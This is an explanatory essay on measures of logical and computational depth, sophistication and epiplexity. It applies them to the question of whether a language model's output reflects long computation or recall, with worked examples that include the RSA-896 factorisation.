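where K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within the limit. The limit is usually a function of the length of x.

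In the worked example of the 10,000-bit string, a limit of a million steps allows the 700-bit program but not the 200-bit one, so the computational depth is 700 − 200 = 500 bits. With a limit of 20,000 steps the depth is 9,840 bits, and with a limit of a billion it is zero.

The formula is much simpler than Bennett's definition, but it uses only the shortest program at each speed, so it can miss a fast explanation spread over many programs. Bennett abandoned his second attempt because of the same weakness. The formula's value also cannot exceed the string's length by more than a small overhead, and Bennett objects to measures in bits partly because they cap an object's complexity according to its size. Once the time limit t is fixed, a string that takes slightly longer than t to compute can score the same as one that takes vastly longer.

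Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues show that many strings have large computational depth. There are fewer than 2^(n−1) programs of at most n − 2 bits, so more than half of all n-bit strings have no such program that prints them within 2^n steps. Each of the first 2^(n/2) of these strings in alphabetical order can be specified by n and its position in the list, which takes about n/2 + log₂ n bits. Its complexity under the time limit is at least n − 1 bits, so its computational depth is nearly n/2. For n = 10,000, there are 2^5,000 such strings, each with a computational depth of nearly 5,000 bits, but 10,000 coin tosses would produce one of them with a probability of 2^(−5,000).

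With a limit of n³ steps, computational depth is close to zero for five of the six strings in the table. These include the digits of π and the pseudorandom bits, since both have short programs that finish well within the limit. Bennett's diagonal string has a computational depth of about n/2.

Computational depth can be used to analyze how long algorithms take. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues weight each input x by 2^(−K^t(x)) and prove that an algorithm takes polynomial time on average under these weights exactly when its running time on each input is at most exponential in the sum of the input's computational depth and the logarithm of its length. An algorithm that is fast on average in this sense can therefore be very slow only on computationally deep inputs. The main step of the proof multiplies 2^(computational depth) by the weight, which leaves 2^(−K(x)), and these terms add up to at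 most 1 over all inputs.

### Sophistication and the Busy Beaver function

Sophistication measures the structure in a string, leaving out its random details. A string x can be described in two parts, a program p and data d from which p computes x. The program must halt on every input, and the two parts together may be at most c bits longer than the shortest program for x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p that meets these conditions. A string of coin tosses has almost no sophistication, because p only has to copy d.

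All six strings in the table have sophistication close to zero. For the zeros, the digits of π and the diagonal string, p is a fixed program and d is the number n. For the pseudorandom bits, p is the generator and d is the seed. The deep string combined with coin tosses is again copied data. The diagonal string's low sophistication is surprising, because the string takes at least 2^n steps to produce.

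Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues nevertheless prove that sophistication and logical depth are almost the same measure on different scales. The Busy Beaver function relates the two scales. Its value at m is the largest number of steps that any halting program of at most m bits can take, and it grows faster than any computable function. To convert a depth into bits, we take the length of the shortest halting program that runs for at least that many steps. This length agrees with the sophistication of x up to terms proportional to the logarithm of the length of x, provided we allow a similar adjustment to the significance.

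On this scale, 2^n steps count as only about log₂ n bits, because a short program given n can count to 2^n. High sophistication therefore indicates running times beyond any familiar function of the string's length, and it does not distinguish a computation that takes a second from one that takes a century.

Some strings have sophistication close to their own length, and they encode solutions to the halting problem for shorter programs. But as Finzi and colleagues explain, a theorem of Chaitin implies that a given system of axioms cannot prove that any particular string has sophistication above some constant, often no more than a few thousand bits. Sophistication is also unstable. For infinitely many strings, a small increase in the allowance c lowers it by at least three quarters of the string's length, so a value means little without its c.

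### Epiplexity

Pseudorandom bits count as simple under both sophistication and logical depth, because both measures are defined as if the seed were available. An observer with limited computing time cannot find the seed and sees only noise. Finzi and colleagues devised epiplexity to measure the structure that such an observer can learn from data.

Let X be a random source of data, and let P be a program that assigns probabilities to possible data, as a language model does. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, choose the P that minimises

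length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The length of this best program is the epiplexity of X. The second term, the average code length of the data under the program, is the time-bounded entropy. It measures how much of the data still looks random to the observer.

For coin tosses, the best program is tiny and assigns every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is near zero and the entropy is n bits. The deep string combined with tosses gives the same values. Pseudorandom bits from a fresh random seed do too, if T is polynomial. Finzi and colleagues prove that these pseudorandom strings have entropy of at least n − 2 − nε bits and epiplexity of at most a constant plus nε, where ε is the negligible advantage a fast test can gain. A string of zeros has almost no epiplexity or entropy. The same is true of the digits of π if T is long enough to compute them. A neural network that never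 learns a method for computing π would treat the digits as random.

Epiplexity is awkward to apply to Bennett's diagonal string because it is one fixed string. A program can store the noisy half, or treat it as random and leave about n/2 bits to encode. The total description lengths are nearly equal, and the definition breaks exact ties in favour of the shorter program, which would make the epiplexity close to zero. The measure is better suited to large datasets, where a program can learn regularities that recur across examples.

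Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method adds up, over training, how far the model's loss (its code length for each new piece of data) lies above the loss of the finished model. The total is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for trivial data, because it falls at once. Only a long, substantial improvement produces a large total. This method isn't rigorous. A stricter one, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's output, takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually ranks datasets similarly. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method naturally gives a signal that takes little enough compute to use directly in training a model.

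The clearest demonstration again uses cellular automata. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 updates from its random starting state. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result, and entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was near zero. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly and epiplexity was high. All three datasets are equally quick to generate, at 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates per example, so shallow data can have high epiplexity. The diagonal string has enormous depth but almost no epiplexity.

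Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Finzi and colleagues can prove only that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. Their estimates for real data are much larger, though still a tiny fraction of the total information. Of three datasets, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games. Small images had the least, and over 99% of their information was random.

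Another experiment with rule 54 shows how a learner can trade program length against running time. Finzi and colleagues compared models that predict the final row directly with models that work through the intermediate rows, much as a chain of thought does. With little computation, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity rose at first as computation increased. The researchers attribute this rise to the model learning more of the moving patterns that rule 54 produces and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step models suddenly gave the shorter total description, and epiplexity fell sharply. These models had probably learned the update rule itself, which is tiny but has to run 48 times, whereas the direct models needed a much longer program to avoid those steps.

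## Why depth cannot be computed and what estimates measure

The depths in the worked example rested on assumptions about every program that prints the 10,000-bit string, such as that none was shorter than 200 bits. No general method can check such assumptions. One can run all the short programs side by side, but at any moment some are still running, and nobody can tell in general which will halt and print the string.

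### Why no computable function limits the running time

No algorithm can compute K(x) for every string x. Suppose one could. A program could then go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This program contains the algorithm, some instructions for the search and the number one million. If it is 50,000 bits long, then a 50,000-bit program prints a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the algorithm is longer, the same argument works with a large enough number m in place of the million, because writing down m takes little more than log₂ m bits.

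In *On the rate of decrease in logical depth*, Antunes and colleagues use this fact to show that no computable function bounds the running times of shortest programs:

1. Suppose there is a computable function φ such that every n-bit string has a shortest program that halts within φ(n) steps.
2. Given a string x of n bits, compute φ(n).
3. List every program up to the length of the print program for x, which is n bits plus a small overhead. The shortest program for x must be on this list.
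4. Run each program on the list for φ(n) steps, and keep those that print x and halt.
5. By assumption, a shortest program for x is among those kept, so the length of the shortest one kept is K(x).
6. This procedure would compute K for every string, which is impossible, so φ does not exist.

Like these running times, depth has no computable bound, even though it also takes longer but faster programs into account. To show this with the probability version, suppose a computable function g(n) bounded the depth of every n-bit string x at 20 bits of significance. Programs that finish within g(n) steps would then contribute at least some fixed fraction of the algorithmic probability P(x). Running all programs for g(n) steps would give P(x) to within a constant factor, and therefore K(x) to within a constant number of bits. An estimate this close is enough for the earlier contradiction, because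 the search program could look for the first string whose estimated complexity exceeds a sufficiently large m.

### Proving depth and proving shallowness

According to *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself*, we can prove with exponential effort that a deep object is deep, but we cannot prove that a shallow object is shallow.

A proof of depth combines two calculations. One runs every program for t steps and adds up 2^(−length) for those that print x, which gives P_t(x). The machine reads at most one bit of its program per step, so there are at most 2^t programs to try. The other calculation puts a lower limit on P(x), which requires only one short program for x. In the worked example, the 200-bit program provides this limit, and comparing it with P_t(x) gives the 500 bits of confidence at a billion steps. No later discovery can overturn that result, because finding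 a shorter slow program would only raise the lower limit on P(x). But running all the programs is infeasible in practice, since even a limit of 1,000 steps allows up to 2^1,000 of them.

A proof that x is shallow has to show that some fast program for x cannot be compressed by s bits. It must therefore rule out every program at least s bits shorter that might output the fast one, including programs that have not halted yet. Chaitin's theorem limits proofs that a string has high complexity, as well as proofs that it has high sophistication, so no such proof exists for long incompressible programs.

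Bennett's rule has an exception. No program can be compressed by more bits than it contains, so a fast program for x that is shorter than s bits proves that x is shallow at significance s. If a loop that prints a million zeros takes 90 bits, the zeros are provably shallow at 100 bits of significance. A page of ordinary prose contains far too much information for this exception to help.

Apart from such simple strings, then, a correct test can return "deep" or "undecided", but never "shallow". Bennett points out that a string that seems random may be the output of a small program so slow that we cannot predict whether it halts. He considers it unavoidable in science that phenomena people do not yet understand look more random and less deep than they are.

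Failing to show that a language model's output is deep does not show that the model retrieved it, because the output might be the result of a long calculation whose short description nobody has found. Evidence of retrieval has to come from another source, such as the training text. If the output appears there, a program of perhaps 60 bits can copy it out. The output is then provably shallow relative to the training text at 100 bits of significance, which establishes that copying was possible.

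Proofs about a known process are often easier than proofs about a string of unknown origin. For example, the counting argument shows that nearly all long sequences of coin tosses are incompressible, but nobody can prove that a particular one is. If a computer can simulate a process in t steps, the slow growth law implies that the result is unlikely to be much deeper than t. Lower limits on depth are harder to prove, Bennett notes, because one must show that no equally simple cause could have produced the same result faster. Such proofs are still possible for some random processes, assuming that strong pseudorandom generators exist.

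### How one bit of significance can change the depth

Bennett introduced the significance level partly to make depth stable, but depth can still change abruptly from one level to the next. Antunes and colleagues studied the largest drop in depth that one extra bit of significance can cause in any string of n bits. They proved that this drop grows faster than every computable function of n but more slowly than the Busy Beaver function.

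Raising the significance level by one bit can lower a string's depth by an amount that no computable function of its length bounds. Take the deepest n-bit string at some small, fixed significance. No computable function of n bounds its depth. At a significance of slightly more than n bits, the print program counts as plausible, so the depth is at most the modest time needed to print the string. About n one-bit increases separate the two levels, so at least one of them must account for about 1/n or more of the total fall. Since no computable function of n bounds the total fall, none bounds 1/n of it either.

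In *Robustness of Logical Depth*, Antunes, Souto and Teixeira had already found n-bit strings whose depth falls from at least 2^n steps to about n log n when the significance rises by a constant number of bits. They used Bennett's second definition, which compares a program's length with K(x). The depth of some strings still falls from at least n to about log n when running times are converted to the Busy Beaver scale, and they conclude that logical depth is not robust.

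That conclusion is too strong for the strings in their proof. The shortest programs for these strings are only a constant number of bits shorter than their print programs, so there was little evidence that the strings were deep. The later theorem is more general because it covers drops at every significance level up to n bits. But a collapse in a string's depth at 5,000 bits of significance does not affect the evidence for its depth at 500 bits.

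A report of a string's depth should state the significance level, and preferably give depths at several levels. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes a string by a curve that gives the length of the shortest program that produces it within each running time. An unstable string's curve has a long flat stretch, where an enormous increase in running time saves hardly any bits.

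### The P = PSPACE barrier

A computer with N bits of memory has 2^N possible states, so it can run for nearly 2^N steps before it halts or repeats a state. One might expect some of these computers to produce results about 2^N steps deep, but nobody can currently prove this without assuming an answer to an open problem in complexity theory.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, and most complexity theorists believe that some problems in PSPACE are not in P.

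Deciding whether a given bit of the computer's memory is a 1 after 2^N steps is a PSPACE problem, because one can simulate the computer in about N bits of memory and count the steps in about N more. If P equals PSPACE, a fast algorithm can compute every bit of the final state in polynomial time. A final state that evolved from a simple starting state would then have a short, fast program, so its depth would be at most polynomial in N. Proving that such a system generates more depth than this would therefore also prove that P and PSPACE differ.

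Bennett's diagonal string avoids the barrier because his algorithm for it uses exponential memory. Strong pseudorandom generators would also avoid it, but their existence is unproven and would imply that P and PSPACE differ.

A proof that P = PSPACE would also answer the better-known question of whether P equals NP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and it lies inside PSPACE, so P = PSPACE would imply P = NP. A proof that P and PSPACE differ would remove the barrier to proofs of depth without necessarily settling P versus NP. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow observed in *Open No More* (2026) that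 none of them brought P versus NP any closer to a solution.

### Ranking images by decompression time

Researchers estimate a language model's computation by deleting reasoning steps, among other methods, but some earlier estimates of depth used only the finished string. In *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity*, Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel (2010) approximated the shortest program with a compressed image file, and depth with the time needed to decompress it.

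They chose 56 black-and-white pictures of 600 × 600 pixels, including faces, handwriting, microprocessors, fractals, plain rectangles and random dots. They compressed each one as a PNG file and used two further programs to make the files as small as possible. Other processes easily disturb such short timings, so they switched off background services, warmed up the processor and cleared the memory cache between measurements. They averaged at least 30 runs, each with the pictures in a different random order.

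The decompression times fell into eight distinct groups. Images of microprocessors, faces, cities, engines and fractals took longest. The random-looking images were in the second-fastest group, next to the plain ones, although they ranked near the top by compressed size. Compressed size and decompression time had no significant correlation. In a separate test, the team added more and more black lines to a white image. Its decompression time rose, levelled off and then fell as the image became almost entirely black.

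Trivial and random images both ranked at the bottom, as one would hope. But the slowest image took only 2.46 times as long to decompress as the fastest, while the largest compressed file was 159.8 times the size of the smallest. A PNG decompressor mostly copies earlier passages, looks up codes and adds differences between neighbouring pixels. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the image, so that time cannot reflect a computation of a trillion steps.

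Decompression time is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound on logical depth, although Zenil and colleagues describe it as a lower bound. The compressed file and the decompressor together form one program that outputs the image. If another plausible program is faster, the depth is below the decompression time. If the file contains redundancy that the compressor missed and can be compressed much further, it is an implausible explanation of the image, and the depth may be far above the decompression time.

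Deep strings are the most likely to be misjudged in this way. In the worked example, a compressor that never finds the 200-bit or the 700-bit program stores the 10,000 bits almost verbatim. Decompression then takes around 20,000 steps, so the string looks as shallow as a string of coin tosses, although it is a billion steps deep. The same happens with Bennett's diagonal string, which a good compressor shortens to half its length and a decompressor restores almost at once.

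Zenil and colleagues suggest averaging over several compressors, which would even out the quirks of each one but would not help with redundancy that all of them miss. They also found low decompression times for images of Rule 30, the cellular automaton from the epiplexity experiments. That is the right result, since generating such an image takes about one cell update per pixel. But rows from the same automaton after 2^100 updates would probably look like similar noise to the compressor and have similar decompression times, whatever their depth.

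### Running trillions of small machines

A more direct approach is to run all the small programs and see what they print. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues did this in *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) with Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of instructions. There are about 26.6 trillion such machines with five states and two symbols. The team ran just over a third of them and deduced the other results from symmetries and a few obvious cases.

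They estimated the complexity of each string as −log₂ of the share of halting machines that print it, which corresponds to the relation between algorithmic probability and K. To compare complexity with depth, they sampled about 2.8 trillion machines, which printed 99,584 different strings. For each string they recorded the fewest instructions any machine used to print it, and the shortest running time among the machines that used that number.

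Estimated complexity had a correlation of 0.83 with the number of instructions, and 0.81 after the team controlled for string length. Its correlation with running time was 0.41, but this fell to −0.06 after the same control. The string 0011110001011 had the highest complexity estimate, about 39 bits, although a machine printed it in only 29 steps. A 41-symbol string, twenty copies of "10" followed by a "1", had a lower estimate of about 33 bits but took 441 steps, and only 710 strings took longer.

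The near-zero correlation fits the theory that complexity and depth are different properties, but it is weak evidence that the running times measure depth. An ordinary loop can print the alternating string in a number of steps roughly proportional to its length. The tiny machine's 441 steps equal 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 41, so it probably sweeps back and forth across the string and adds two symbols each time. Its running time is long because the machine is inefficient. Bennett also required strings of more than a few thousand bits, and these have at most a few dozen.

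Soler-Toscano and colleagues also report that, among the machines that produce a given string, those with the fewest instructions were the fastest. A deep string would instead have a short program that runs much slower than its long ones. Five-state machines may be too small to show this trade-off between program length and running time.

Another problem is that the team stopped every machine after 500 steps, so no string could appear deeper than that. They fitted an exponential curve to the running times and estimated the chance that a halting machine runs for longer than 500 steps at about 6 × 10^(−173). But when they checked 12.3 billion random machines, 50 halted between 500 and 5,000 steps, so the curve is badly wrong for long runs. One five-state machine, already known at the time, halts only after 47,176,870 steps. These rare slow machines matter for depth, although leaving them out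 barely affects the complexity estimates, which depend on how often each string appears.

Testing every machine quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows. There are 26^12 machines with six states, or about 95 quadrillion, and many more of them run for a very long time.

Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2015), in *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results*, applied the same kind of estimate to sequences of animal behaviour and reported, for example, that fruit flies' flight patterns were not random even without external stimuli. Zenil and his colleagues prefer enumeration because it can in principle find short programs that ordinary compressors miss, such as those for the digits of π, but a table of ten instructions can express very few such programs.

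*Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) counts the levels of inference needed to derive a result from a set of stored facts. This number corresponds to relative logical depth only under several assumptions. One is that no program can produce the result substantially faster than a derivation can. That assumption excludes shortcuts, but depth is hard to establish in large part because undiscovered shortcuts may exist.

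### Versions of depth with limited computing power

Depth becomes computable if its definition ignores programs that run for too long. Moser's *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* describes the resulting versions and Bennett's original as comparisons between two classes of observers. An infinite sequence is deep if, for every observer in one class, some observer in the other does better by a required margin, for instance by compressing the sequence more. Moser compares this to a book of Chinese poetry, which looks like random symbols to people who cannot read Chinese but is worth studying for those who can.

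Bennett's strong depth compares compression under computable time limits with Kolmogorov complexity, which has no time limit. *Relativized depth* (2021) notes that every infinite sequence a program can generate is shallow under this definition. This holds however slow the program is, because its running time is a computable limit. Strong depth therefore cannot distinguish sequences that programs generate quickly from those they generate slowly.

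The table shows what other versions use in place of Bennett's contest, and what each one loses, according to Moser.

| Version | Observers compared | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive depth | Computable compressors against each other | Every computable sequence is still shallow |
| Distinguishing depth | Fast programs that produce a string against fast programs that only recognise it | Nobody has proved that deep sequences exist |
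| Predictor-based depth | Polynomial-time predictors against each other | The predictors cannot see the earlier bits of the sequence |
| Finite-state depth | Compressors with a fixed, finite memory against each other | Such compressors are extremely weak |
| Monotone polynomial depth | Polynomial-time compressors against each other | The slow growth law covers only a restricted kind of conversion |

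Distinguishing depth would be empty if recognising a string were never easier than producing it, but then integers could be factored in polynomial time. Most other versions of depth also have a slow growth law only for restricted procedures. If the observers have little computing power, a more powerful procedure can create depth that they cannot trace to its source.

Moser's monotone version of depth has a natural example of a deep sequence, based on Levin complexity. A string's Levin complexity is the smallest sum of program length and the logarithm of running time among programs that output the string. Unlike K, it is computable. Moser proves that the list showing which strings are random by this measure is deep when linear-time compressors are compared with polynomial-time ones. Each random string is shallow, but identifying which strings are random takes a lot of computation.

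*Polynomial Depth, Highness and Lowness for E* (2016) instead measures the gap between a sequence's complexity under a polynomial time limit and its complexity under an exponential one. The same idea works for a single finite string x with any short time limit t and longer limit T. The gap K^t(x) − K^T(x) can be computed by running every program up to the length of the print program for T steps. Computational depth is not computable because it contains the unlimited K.

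For a 10,000-bit string, that means more than 2^9,000 programs, even though most bit strings are not valid programs. A much faster method would distinguish pseudorandom strings from coin tosses, as would a compressor that shortened the pseudorandom ones.

The time limit also introduces a new kind of error. If the only short program for a string takes longer than T steps, the string looks random under both limits and the gap is close to zero. Bennett's definition would leave such a string undecided until somebody found the program, but the computable version classifies it as shallow.

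## What a deep output shows about how it was produced

Suppose that somebody overcomes these obstacles and proves that a page written by a language model is deep. It is tempting to conclude that the model worked hard to produce it:

1. The output is deep.
2. By the slow growth law, a fast process almost never turns shallow strings into deep ones.
3. Therefore the model carried out a long computation.

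A deep output shows that the model itself did a long computation only if the model's weights and prompt are both shallow. The slow growth law limits how much depth a fast process can add to what it starts with, and a model starts with its weights and a prompt. If either is already deep, the output shows only that a long computation took place somewhere in its history.

*Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (Antunes, Matos and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a book on number theory. All its theorems follow from a few definitions, so apart from its wording the book has very low Kolmogorov complexity. If a sender transmits only the theorems, the receiver has to spend a long time reconstructing the proofs, whereas a receiver who gets the whole book can use it at once. Either way, the receiver ends up with the same deep book. The book is evidence that somebody did a lot of work, but not of who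 did it. A model that has memorised the book is like the receiver who got all of it. When the model prints a chapter, the chapter is as deep as the original, even though the model has only copied it.

Antunes and colleagues call depth a lower bound on computation time "in absence of auxiliary information". A language model doesn't meet that condition, because its weights are a large body of auxiliary information.

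The long computation may also be much older than the training text. Bennett remarked that the pull-tab he found probably made the ground around it nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer. A page of gossip is probably deep for a similar reason, since its vocabulary, names and allusions are hard to explain without a long history of language and culture, although nobody has proved this of any particular page. When an audience member asked how the beer-can top compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, Bennett answered that the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much". The Alhambra would add depth only if it contained evidence of processes that a civilisation could lack and still make beer cans. By the same reasoning, a difficult proof may be hardly deeper than the gossip, so depth measured from nothing is a poor test even for text that the model has never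 seen.

### Four baselines

Using relative depth fixes the argument. If an output is d-deep relative to some information z, with s bits of significance, then a short procedure given only z is very unlikely to have produced it in fewer than d steps. If the procedure used coin tosses, the probability is around 2^(−s). This inference is valid for any z, but it applies to a model only if z includes all the information the model had.

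*Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* makes a similar distinction for databases that answer logical queries. It separates a minimal core of facts, none of which follows from the others, from the full store, which also includes saved results of earlier derivations. A query may need a long derivation from the core but only a single lookup in the store.

For a language model, there are four natural choices of z.

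| Information available at the start | What a deep output would establish | Where the long computation could have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The output has a long history of some kind | Anywhere, from the evolution of language to the model's run |
| The prompt | The output does not follow quickly from the prompt alone | In the work behind the training text, in training, or in the run |
| The prompt and the training text | The output is not a copy or a quick combination of existing text | In training or in the run |
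| The prompt and the weights | No quick route leads from the weights to the output | In the run, including any tools the model used |

Measuring an output's depth relative to the prompt excludes the user's own work. If a user pastes in a proof and asks for better formatting, the result is shallow relative to the prompt, however deep the proof is. But if the prompt contains only a theorem's statement, a proof the model recites from memory can be as deep relative to the prompt as one it has just found.

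Measuring a proof's depth relative to the training text discounts the work of the people who wrote that text. A memorised proof becomes shallow, because a short program can quickly copy it out. A proof that stayed deep would be new in a strong sense, since no quick procedure could assemble it from existing pieces. The model might still have produced it quickly, because training is a very long computation and the weights may store results or methods that are not in the text.

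Only the weights represent what the model had when it started to answer, and most of the training text is not stored in them. For example, Erdős Problem 397 was solved in 2012. If that solution was in the training text, a proof based on it is shallow relative to the text. The same proof may still be deep relative to the weights if they did not retain the solution, in which case the model would have had to work it out again.

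Measuring the depth of the weights and the output together, as a single long string, does not remove the need for a conditional measure. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* proves that, on the Busy Beaver scale, the depth of a pair (x, y) is approximately the larger of the depth of x and the depth of y relative to x. Intuitively, doing two computations in succession takes at most twice as long as the longer one, and a factor of two is negligible on that scale. If the weights are deeper than anything a single run could add, the pair is as deep as the weights alone, whether the output is a new proof or a greeting.

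The weights are the right baseline for measuring depth, but depth relative to them is extremely hard to prove. A proof would have to show that no fast program could produce the output from the weights, which are billions of numbers whose organisation nobody fully understands. Some of these numbers may encode the answer in a form that no researcher has recognised.

### The model's own run as an upper limit

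An upper limit on this depth is much easier to find. In greedy decoding, the model always writes the token with the highest probability, so the weights and the prompt determine the output. If the baseline includes the software that runs the model as well as the weights, a program of a few bits can run the model on the prompt and print the answer. A program this short can't be compressed by more than a few bits, so it is a plausible explanation of the output. The output's depth relative to the weights and the prompt therefore can't exceed the length of the run that produced it.

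A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A model with 8 billion weights that writes 1,000 tokens, including its chain of thought, performs about 16 trillion operations, ignoring the work of reading the prompt. Its output can therefore be at most about 16 trillion operations deep relative to what the model started with. The limit also applies to the final answer alone, because a program can generate the chain of thought and then discard it.

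If somebody proved that an output was 10 trillion operations deep relative to the weights and the prompt, the proof would show that most of the work in the run was unavoidable, because no short program could have extracted the same output from the weights much faster. It would also show that the run took at least 10 trillion operations, but anyone with a record of the run can already find its length by counting tokens.

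Even that would not distinguish calculation from recall, because recall also takes forward passes. The weights do not store a memorised poem as text that a program can copy. Running the model may be the quickest way to recover it, in which case a 500-token poem is about 500 forward passes deep relative to the weights. The exact wording of a bland paragraph may be equally deep, since a program that skips the forward passes needs some other way to obtain every word. Depth relative to the weights becomes informative when it greatly exceeds the number of forward passes needed to write the answer directly. If a 20-token answer were 5,000 forward passes deep, producing it would have required most of the preceding chain of thought, or some other computation of similar length.

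Most systems sample each token at random according to its probability rather than decoding greedily, so a program that reproduces the output must contain a record of the random choices. If a chain of thought has 2,000 tokens and each carries one bit of surprise on average, the record takes about 2,000 bits. Bennett's final definition still counts this longer program as plausible, because coin tosses are almost always incompressible. The upper limit therefore still holds, except that sampling can by luck yield an output deeper than the run. The chance of this, with k bits of significance, is about 2^(−k), ignoring a constant.

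If a company runs a model a million times and publishes only the best result, the chance of a lucky hit rises by up to a factor of a million, which cancels about 20 bits of significance. Alternatively, one can treat the million runs and the selection as one long computation and use its total length as the limit.

Software usually replaces the coin tosses with a pseudorandom generator. With a 64-bit seed, a program of little more than 64 bits reproduces the whole run. If the extra instructions fit into 36 bits, the program is too short to be compressed by 100 bits, so the limit holds with certainty at that significance level.

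When a model runs code or searches the web, the tool's computation also counts towards the length of the run, and any text the search returns counts as information the model received. A count of the model's tokens leaves out both the tool's computation and the work that went into producing that text.

The number of operations a model performs does not set a lower limit on the depth of its output. When asked to repeat a 1,000-token passage from the prompt, the 8-billion-weight model again performs about 16 trillion operations, though a copying program would need only a few thousand steps.

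### Factoring RSA-896

The security of RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. RSA-896 is such a product, 896 bits long, which its creators published as a challenge. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring it on 19 September 2026 with Claude, a language model from Anthropic, and gives both prime factors, each 135 decimal digits (448 bits) long.

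Almost all the computation that found the factors happened in a tool, rather than in a long chain of thought written by Claude. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the processors that also run language models. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs working continuously. Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the job used idle machines.

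The number N has factors p and q. A very short program can find p from N by trying every possible divisor, but that would take around 2^447 divisions. Good factoring software is far faster but much longer than 448 bits, so its length would dominate the comparison. It is simplest to treat the software as given, along with N. A command of perhaps 20 bits then produces p after 30 GPU-years.

The fast alternative is to store p and print it, which takes 448 bits. The program doesn't need to store q, because dividing N by p gives it immediately. The 20-bit command would generate everything in the print program, so the print program is compressible by about 430 bits.

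A method that the mathematician Don Coppersmith published in 1996 reduces this figure. If p and q are about the same size, the method recovers p quickly from N and the first half of p's bits, though practical versions need slightly more than half. A fast program therefore has to store only about 224 bits of p instead of all 448, and that program is compressible by about 200 bits.

A program can leave out more bits and guess them, but each omitted bit doubles the number of attempts. If one attempt takes a GPU one second, 2^29 attempts take 17 GPU-years, which is still less than the 30 GPU-years of the full factorisation. The program can therefore omit another 29 bits. So by known methods, p is about 30 GPU-years deep relative to N and the software, with around 175 bits of significance left.

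These figures hold only if no much better method exists, which nobody has proved. A short and fast factoring algorithm would make p shallow relative to N. The figures also apply only to ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a sufficiently large quantum computer factor N quickly. If such a machine produced p, the step count for an ordinary computer would greatly exceed the number of steps the machine took.

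The choice of baseline completely changes the verdict on p:

- **With nothing available, p is shallow.** Its creators chose a prime at random, so hardly any program explains it better than one that prints it. Even N and its factors together are shallow, because a program can store p and q and multiply them.
- **Relative to N and the factoring software, p is deep**, as far as anyone knows.
- **Relative to N and a collection of text that includes Weis's page, p is shallow.** A short program can copy it from the page.
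- **Relative to N and a model's weights, the answer depends on what training stored.** Two models that print the same 135 digits can differ in this respect.

Publication of the factors made a correct answer weaker evidence of computation, although the digits and their depth relative to N stayed the same. Before September 2026, a correct answer from a model would have needed an extraordinary explanation. A model trained on later text may just be reciting the factors. Even the earlier answer would not have proved that the model factored N, because the creators of the challenge knew the primes before they computed the product, and the model could have seen a leaked copy.

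A run that is too short for any known method of calculating the output is strong evidence that the model retrieved it. At ten trillion operations per second, 30 GPU-years amount to about 10^22 operations. A model with a trillion weights that writes a million tokens without tools performs about 2 × 10^18, which is 5,000 times too few. If it prints p, it either had information about p in advance or used a factoring method far better than the known ones. Now that the factors are public, recall is by far the more likely explanation. A long enough run would make calculation possible, but the model could still have recalled p.

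Factoring is an unusually simple example because N has only one pair of prime factors. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* mentions a discussion of the depth of another search result, a colouring of a 17 × 17 grid. Each of the 289 squares must have one of four colours, and no rectangle may have four corners of the same colour. Writing out a colouring takes 578 bits. A short search program can find the first valid colouring in alphabetical order, but a different search will probably find a different colouring, and a program for that one must also specify which one it is. Reordering the rows, columns and colours of one solution yields up to 2^101 others, so up to 101 of the 578 bits may record an arbitrary choice, which is no evidence of a long search.

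Proofs have this feature to a much greater degree. A theorem has many proofs, each of which can be written in many ways. A page of mathematics may contain thousands of bits, but most may reflect choices of notation and phrasing. Only the bits that a slow search would derive and a fast program would have to store count towards significance.

### Short answers are weak evidence

A very long calculation can have a very short result. Bennett mentions whether White has a winning strategy in chess. Settling this by working through the game would take an enormous amount of computation, but the answer is a single yes or no. A program can store that answer in one bit, and a coin toss gets it right half the time. A correct yes-or-no answer therefore provides at most about one bit of evidence that anyone did the computation, no matter how hard the question is.

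Arithmetic questions are only slightly better. Suppose a tester asks a model to add 32 random integers between −9 and 9. The sum can range from −288 to 288, but values near zero are much more likely. The standard deviation is about 31, so a typical sum carries about 7 bits of information. A program that ignores the integers and contains the right answer is therefore only about 7 bits longer than one that contains no answer. Guessing zero, the most likely sum, succeeds about once in 78 attempts.

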